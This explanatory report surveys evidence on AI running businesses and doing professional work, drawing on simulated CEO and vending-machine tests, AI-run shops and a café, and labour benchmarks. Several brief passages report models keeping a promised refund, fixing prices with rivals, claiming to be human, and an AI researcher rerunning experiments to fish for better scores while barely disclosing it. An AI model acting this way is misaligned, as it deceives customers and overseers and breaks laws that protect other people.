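Two simulations from 2026 tested some of the strongest models over a longer period, without human players. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model $1 million to run a software start-up for 500 simulated days. The model had to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers, but could not directly see how satisfied customers were. Each of the 16 models had three attempts.

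| Player | Cash at the end of its best run | Attempts that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. That failure rate would matter more to shareholders than the best run, because a real company gets only one attempt. The fixed-rule program looks better than it should, since Chen and colleagues tried many versions of its rules and reported the best. Still, it beat all 16 models without using a language model. The better models also made smaller errors when forecasting their cash four weeks ahead, which is some evidence that forecasting skill helps them.

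Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, put eight AI-run companies into the same market, each with $500,000 in cash. Over 500 days, the newer GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000. A fixed-rule program lost $47,000, and five of the eight models lost more. Sol gained partly at its rivals' expense. When it took the fixed-rule program's place, that company earned $132,000 more and the other seven together earned $221,000 less. AI-Radar's *YC-Bench* describes a test that seems easier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned $200,000 into $1.27 million on average, though many other models ended with less than they started with.

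The best models can evidently run a simulated company at a profit, but not reliably. The results also depend on the software used to run the model. The two best models both did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them through their developers' coding tools instead of a simple program written for the test. A more careful setup might produce better results than any published so far.

### Vending machines, a shop and a café

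Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety, has done much of the research on businesses run by AI. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs a vending machine for a year and deals with late deliveries, refund demands and dishonest suppliers. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

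In one round of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a test published in August 2026, three newer models ran competing vending machines, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)). This balance is less than a fifth of Andon's estimate, but competition makes the two figures hard to compare.

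Models have also run real businesses, with people to do the physical work.

| Business | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, first phase, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over about a month |
| Anthropic's office shops, second phase, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No profit by August |
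| Café in Stockholm, from April 2026 | Google Gemini | No profit by November |

In 2025, Anthropic had an AI run a small shop in its lunchroom, consisting of a fridge and some baskets. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the AI was good at finding suppliers but poor at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. It also claimed for a short time to be a person.

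Another report called *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools, such as customer records and a display of what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes, which Anthropic described as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy, was to make the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

It also appointed a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, which didn't help much. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. If a worker and a manager each miss 20 per cent of mistakes, only 4 per cent get past both when their misses are independent,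 but the full 20 per cent do when they miss the same ones.

People could still talk the agents into bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until someone told them about the law. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too generous in business.

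Andon Market and the café are bigger tests. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the San Francisco shop, gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. An early account, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, put revenue at only $2,000. In it, one of Andon's founders said Luna could do each task individually but something more strategic might be missing. The O-ring model would predict this, since a shop with good shelves and fair prices still fails if nobody wants its products.

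Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona, the AI manager of a Stockholm café, arranged the electricity, permits and wholesale accounts competently. But it then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it failed to order bread. Andon says this happened because earlier orders no longer fit in the text the model can process at once. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. At $7 a purchase, ten sales bring in $70, which is less than one barista's pay for a full shift.

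The losses show that doing well in a simulation has not yet been enough to run a small shop at a profit, let alone a company with thousands of employees. They don't prove that AI manages worse than a typical beginner, because many new shops and cafés run by people also lose money, and neither business can be compared with a similar one run by people.

### Negotiating and managing people

AI agents can complete simple negotiations without help. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold belongings for the company's staff, who did not approve the individual deals. Agents do worse when the other side wants to exploit them, as the office shop's customers did.

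In the simulations, models have also done things that would get a human executive into serious trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and people have gone to prison for it.

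Managing staff is partly paperwork, which AI does well. When the Stockholm café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna, the AI manager of a store in San Francisco, had more trouble enforcing rules. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff told it to look up its own policy, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon's co-founder thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

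None of this tests whether AI can motivate people to work harder, stay longer or accept an unpopular change. Luna's employees have a contract and guaranteed pay from Andon Labs, so their loyalty to the AI hardly matters. The office shop's AI chief executive sent rousing messages, but only to another AI.

### What the law requires

Company law reserves some executive work for people, however good AI becomes. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a "natural person", which excludes companies and software. Directors must inform themselves properly before making a decision (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company rather than for their own benefit (the duty of loyalty). Courts also expect them to have some system for learning about serious legal problems.

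Directors who meet these duties are usually safe from liability even if a decision turns out badly. A board may therefore ask an AI model whether to buy a competitor, question the analysis and then follow it, but it can't leave the vote to the model. Britain's Companies Act 2006 similarly requires a company to have at least one human director, and directors to exercise independent judgement. In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must also personally certify its accounts, and a wilfully false certificate carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

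Rules on board membership vary. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund made an AI system called SKAI a voting director in October 2025. SKAI has only one vote and the other directors are people, so it is far from controlling the board.

Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *Should GenAI Do Strategy?* paraphrases the strategy professor Felipe Csaszar as arguing that companies can't outsource goal-setting or accountability to AI, because the executive can go bankrupt or to jail and the AI will not. The limits on goal-setting and accountability are of different kinds. AI can write down a goal, as the office shop's AI chief executive did when it set a quarterly sales target of $15,000. But a company's purpose depends on what its owners want, and would still be their decision if AI models improved.

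| Function | What AI has managed so far | Must a person do it in a US listed company? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Good with written material | No, but directors must inform themselves |
| Forecasting | Some skill over weeks, little evidence over years | No |
| Allocating money | Profitable in some simulations, unreliable | For decisions that need the board's approval |
| Setting goals | Can propose targets | The board must approve the main ones |
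| Negotiating | Simple deals, easily exploited | No, but the company answers for the result |
| Motivating people | Hiring and warnings, no real test of motivation | No, but employment law binds the company |
| Being accountable | Cannot be sued or punished | Yes |

Legal bottlenecks appear in only a few rows, so the law is not the main thing keeping AI out of most executive work. Even if Delaware dropped its rule, few boards would appoint a model that goes bankrupt in one attempt out of three. If models became reliable, the law would still protect the jobs of a dozen directors and a few officers at each company, but not those of the hundreds of middle managers below them, who sign no accounts and have no vote on the board.

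### Predictions about managers

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle-management positions. It expected AI to take over scheduling, reporting and monitoring performance. Software can do much of this work, so that part of the prediction was reasonable.

The employment part of Gartner's prediction is almost certainly wrong. At most a fifth of executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey reported any effect of AI on headcount or productivity, and nearly all of those executives' firms would have had to remove more than half of their middle managers for Gartner to be right. An even smaller share of firms in the Census Bureau's survey reported an effect on employment, though many of the firms surveyed are too small to have middle managers.

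| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2024: a fifth of organisations use AI to remove over half of middle managers | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Sebastian Siemiatkowski of Klarna, 2025: AI can already do all jobs, including his | Already true when he said it | Wrong on the evidence so far |
| Anthropic, June 2025: AI middle managers are plausibly on the horizon | None | Cannot be scored |
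| Sundar Pichai of Google, 2025: a chief executive's work may be among the easier jobs for AI one day | None | Cannot be scored |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025: OpenAI should be the first big company with an AI chief executive | None | Cannot be scored |

A chief executive who says AI could do his job takes little personal risk, because no board is about to replace him with it. All of these forecasters except Gartner also run companies that sell AI or tell investors how much money it saves them. Anthropic made the most careful forecast, saying it did not know whether AI managers would replace existing jobs or appear mainly in new kinds of business.

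Companies have nevertheless been giving each manager more people to supervise. In Gallup's surveys, the average US manager's team had 12.1 people in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. Small businesses that use the payroll company Gusto had nearly six other employees for every manager in 2025, up from a little over three in 2019.

If every manager supervises k people, including the managers one level down, a company with N non-managers needs about N/(k − 1) managers. A company with 10,000 non-managers and teams of six therefore needs about 2,000 managers. To remove half of them, it would have to raise the average team size to 11. Gallup's increase is much smaller and implies about 11 per cent fewer managers for the same workforce. But if a fifth of equally large companies had each removed half their managers, the total would have fallen by a similar amount, 10 per cent, so the average team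 size alone can't rule out Gartner's forecast. The surveys about AI's effects are stronger evidence against it.

Much of the flattening also has other causes. In September 2024, Amazon told its divisions to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15 per cent within about six months, which means at least 13 per cent fewer managers if the number of other staff stays the same. It said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy after years of rapid hiring. The change at Gusto's customers began in 2019, well before generative AI was widely used.

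The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of people in management occupations rose from about 8 million in 2019 to 10.5 million in 2023, including a little over 200,000 chief executives in both years. Changes in its methods account for some of the increase. The count can also rise while teams get bigger, because many people with "manager" in their title supervise nobody. These figures also end before companies had AI that could do much of a manager's work.

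### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

Far more managers take advice from AI than lose their jobs to it. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran the best experiment on such advice in Kenya and reported it in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4-based mentor to consult over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. The trial lasted five months and measured the advice's effect on revenue and profit.

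On average, the AI mentor made no clear difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8 per cent worse than similar owners without it. In the customer service study, by contrast, the weakest agents gained the most.

At first, Otis and colleagues suspected that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. They later found that struggling and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different parts of the answers. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. This part of the study is exploratory, so its findings are less certain than the difference in the two groups' business results.

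Generic advice can easily do harm. Suppose a shopkeeper who buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 is advised to cut her price by 10 per cent. Her profit on each sale would fall from 20 shillings to 10, and she would have to sell twice as many to earn the same. A shopkeeper who knows her margins will ignore the advice. The customer service tool left much less to the agent's judgement, because it proposed a reply to the specific problem, based on what had worked for good agents.

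GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might prompt the owner for margins before recommending a price cut. But the owner would still need to know them and to recognise bad advice.

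## Tests of AI alone, people alone and people with AI

The Kenyan trial compared business owners with and without an AI mentor. To find out whether AI could replace a worker, researchers also have to measure what AI does by itself. Two tests now measure this for paid work. In 2026 the best models matched or beat professionals on about four-fifths of the tasks in one, but finished less than a sixth of the projects in the other.

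### A document or a whole project

OpenAI built the test with the higher scores, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Each task has detailed instructions and usually some reference files, and requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides. Other professionals then compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

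Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, won or tied 48 per cent of comparisons in autumn 2025. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50 per cent.

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, designed a harder test. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects, mostly by paying freelancers for copies of work they had already done. The projects include building plans, animations, games and data analysis. An AI agent gets the original brief and files, and three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where most of the three judge that a reasonable client would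 accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or about six projects. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent of the value, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. More than a third of all the AI deliverables were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Nearly half were of poor quality, and 18 per cent had corrupt or unusable files.

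Scores had risen a lot by mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder puts Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent, a difference of less than one project. Some of the improvement came from the newer models having better supporting software than the first ones.

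| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a professional needs | 2.3 hours | 11.5 hours |
| AI succeeds if | It wins or ties a blind comparison | A client would accept its work as at least as good |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 48% | 2.5% |
| Score in 2026 | 83% (GPT-5.4) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| AI does best at | Work of rental and stock clerks | Sound effects, logos, reports, simple data charts |
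| AI does worst at | Work of film and video editors | Architecture, games, long videos |

The GDPval entries for particular occupations are rough, since OpenAI's public set of 220 tasks has only five per occupation.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GDPval tasks have a median length of 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), so a typical freelance project is about five times as long. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that succeeds at each task 48 per cent of the time would complete 0.48^5 = 2.5 per cent of the projects, which happens to match the actual score in 2025.

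The same calculation overestimates the results for 2026. With a success rate of 83 per cent per task, AI should finish 39 per cent of projects, more than twice Fable 5's score and six times GPT-5.5's. Something besides length must be lowering the scores. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to AI's inability to check work that has to be seen or heard. An agent can run a program and read the error message, but it has much more trouble noticing that a house has different windows in two drawings.

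Most office workers produce memos and spreadsheets rather than 3D models, so GDPval's tasks are closer to their work than the freelance test's are. But GDPval's instructions already specify what the client wants, and finding that out is a large part of many jobs. The freelance test also supplies a complete brief, and it excludes projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. A perfect score on both tests would therefore not show whether AI could do a whole job.

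The research group Epoch AI tested six models more directly, on real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, and research is probably harder to automate than most office work.

### METR's time horizon

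METR, which ran the trials of software developers, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. The model may finish much sooner than a person would.

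METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a person needs time t for a task, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for the best model of 2024 and 6 hours for the best of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

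The pace of doubling is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

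Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The larger doubt is whether the trend applies outside software. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. METR's newest tests include some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than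 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why success half the time is not enough

A 50 per cent success rate would be too low for a bookkeeper running payroll, and a model's horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. For a hypothetical model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours and an 80 per cent horizon one-fifth as long, METR's curve gives the other two rows of the table.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
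|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is especially rough, because Fithian's results show the curve fits short tasks badly. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve's shape didn't change, AI would do a 40-hour task with 95 per cent reliability after another 20 months, in mid-2028.

An unreliable model can still save a lot of labour if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, or c hours to check the AI's attempt, and redoes the work whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the person spends on average

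c + (1 − p) × T

hours, which is less than T whenever p is greater than c/T. With a 10-hour task, a 2-hour check and success half the time, she spends 7 hours instead of 10. So AI that fails half the time could reduce the number of people an employer needs by 30 per cent, if the amount of work stays the same. It could not replace them all, because somebody has to be able to do the task when the AI fails.

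Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI performs worse in everyday work than in METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing in a day, far more than a researcher's daily pay.

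*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts this gap at 133 times. Its figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about 12 minutes, which it compares with 26.7 hours. The 26.7 hours comes from extending METR's trend with another index, not from measurements on tasks. The measured 80 per cent horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026 and was on course for about 6 by the end of the year, so the real gap is more like 15 to 30 times. The internal figure would also be too low if some of what people ask of agents at work is impossible for anyone, as it may be. Because the gap is still large, an employer deciding whether to cut staff should pay more attention to the internal figures than to METR's.

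### AI research as a hard example

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research, as well as the best models and plenty of money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September its systems could work as a "research intern", doing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That forecast is specific enough to score if the company keeps to a similar definition. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

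Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could make a discovery without a person telling them what to look for. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training a model. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

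Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35 per cent on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Both models also repeated almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them.

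Two newer models could not fully match the human paper, even though it was probably in their training data, so thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty. The misleading write-ups also matter for employment, because a company saves much less labour if it has to repeat every experiment to check whether the AI's result is real. In that case, c gets close to T in the formula for checking.

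In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported a test with more open-ended questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes it in plainer language. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach. Still, the outcome fits Epoch's finding and METR's results on judgement.

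AI has still sped up research. METR studied Anthropic and estimated that its models have been improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the published version. If the estimate is roughly right, AI that can't yet do a researcher's whole job has already made researchers much more productive.

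### Two ways to judge a person working with AI

Many people who say that AI "works best with a human" have shown only that a person does better work with AI than without it. To support the claim, they would also need to show that the person and AI together do better than AI alone.

Suppose a loan officer and an AI each judge 100 applications. The officer gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the officer is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. The officer then sees the AI's answers and has to decide which answer to use in the 30 cases where only one is right. If she chooses correctly in a share q of those cases, the pair gets 60 + 30q right.

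She would get 75 right by tossing a coin, which is more than the 70 she got alone but fewer than the AI's 80. To beat both, she would have to choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time. If she always chose correctly, she would get 90.

Now suppose the AI improves and gets 95 applications right, including 28 that the officer gets wrong, while she is right on only 3 that the AI gets wrong. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in more than 28 of these 31 cases, or over 90 per cent. She can now add at most 3 correct decisions, down from 10, and she has many more chances to overrule a correct answer.

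In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. They did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines gains and losses, as the loan example would predict. Combining people and AI improved the result where people alone were better than the AI, but worsened it where the AI alone was better. The losses came mainly in decisions, such as spotting fake reviews or diagnosing disease. In creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone, although only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. One likely reason for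 the difference is that a writer can keep the good half of a draft and rewrite the rest, while a loan officer has to accept or reject the whole answer.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used a modern chatbot. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 study also gained nothing on average from an accurate model.

### The consultants

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on office work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They recruited 758 consultants at BCG and gave GPT-4 to some of them at random. One group worked on 18 small tasks related to inventing and selling a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. Weaker consultants gained the most, as in the study of support agents.

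The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet suggested a different answer from the one a careful reader would find in the staff interviews. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI got it right. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right, although their reports were more persuasive.

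Newer models would probably solve that problem, but they still fail at some tasks, and users often can't tell in advance which. The experiment showed that GPT-4 improved consultants' work on most tasks, but it didn't test GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't show how much the consultants added.

### Do people still add something as models improve?

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a second person to someone using AI therefore barely raised the average score. But pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas, which may matter most to a company looking for its next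 product.

Bean and colleagues tested medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Language models given a full written description of a case named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Nearly 1,300 members of the British public tried to work out what was wrong in the same cases. Those who could ask a model succeeded less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than those who used whatever they would normally use. People left out important symptoms when they asked the model, or didn't act on its good suggestions.

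That result looks bad for people working with AI, but it also shows a limit of testing AI alone. The models did well because somebody had already collected the facts and written them down. A doctor collects those facts by asking questions, and an employer who replaced her with AI would need a system that could do that too.

People therefore help most when they know something the AI doesn't, as with the bookkeeper's unexplained card payment, or can recognise a bad result. They help least when they second-guess a more accurate model that has the same information. This will become more common as models improve, and an employer who keeps a person involved to improve quality may get worse decisions. There is little evidence on the strongest models of 2026, because most tests of them leave people out.

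### How forecasts of AI's abilities have done

Many older predictions about particular jobs expected AI too soon, but more recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly expected them too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
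| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
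| AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | A Millennium Prize problem apparently solved in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code fits this pattern, at least for his own company.

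Todd's list is skewed towards mathematics, programming and revenue, which are easy to measure, and AI has improved fastest where answers are easy to check. He might have found less of a surprise in tasks such as judging research ideas or calming an angry customer, but nobody had made comparable forecasts about those.

Revising a forecast after one striking result can also be a mistake. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She also warned that the true figure for that model could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from a different set of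 tasks.

Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none so far.
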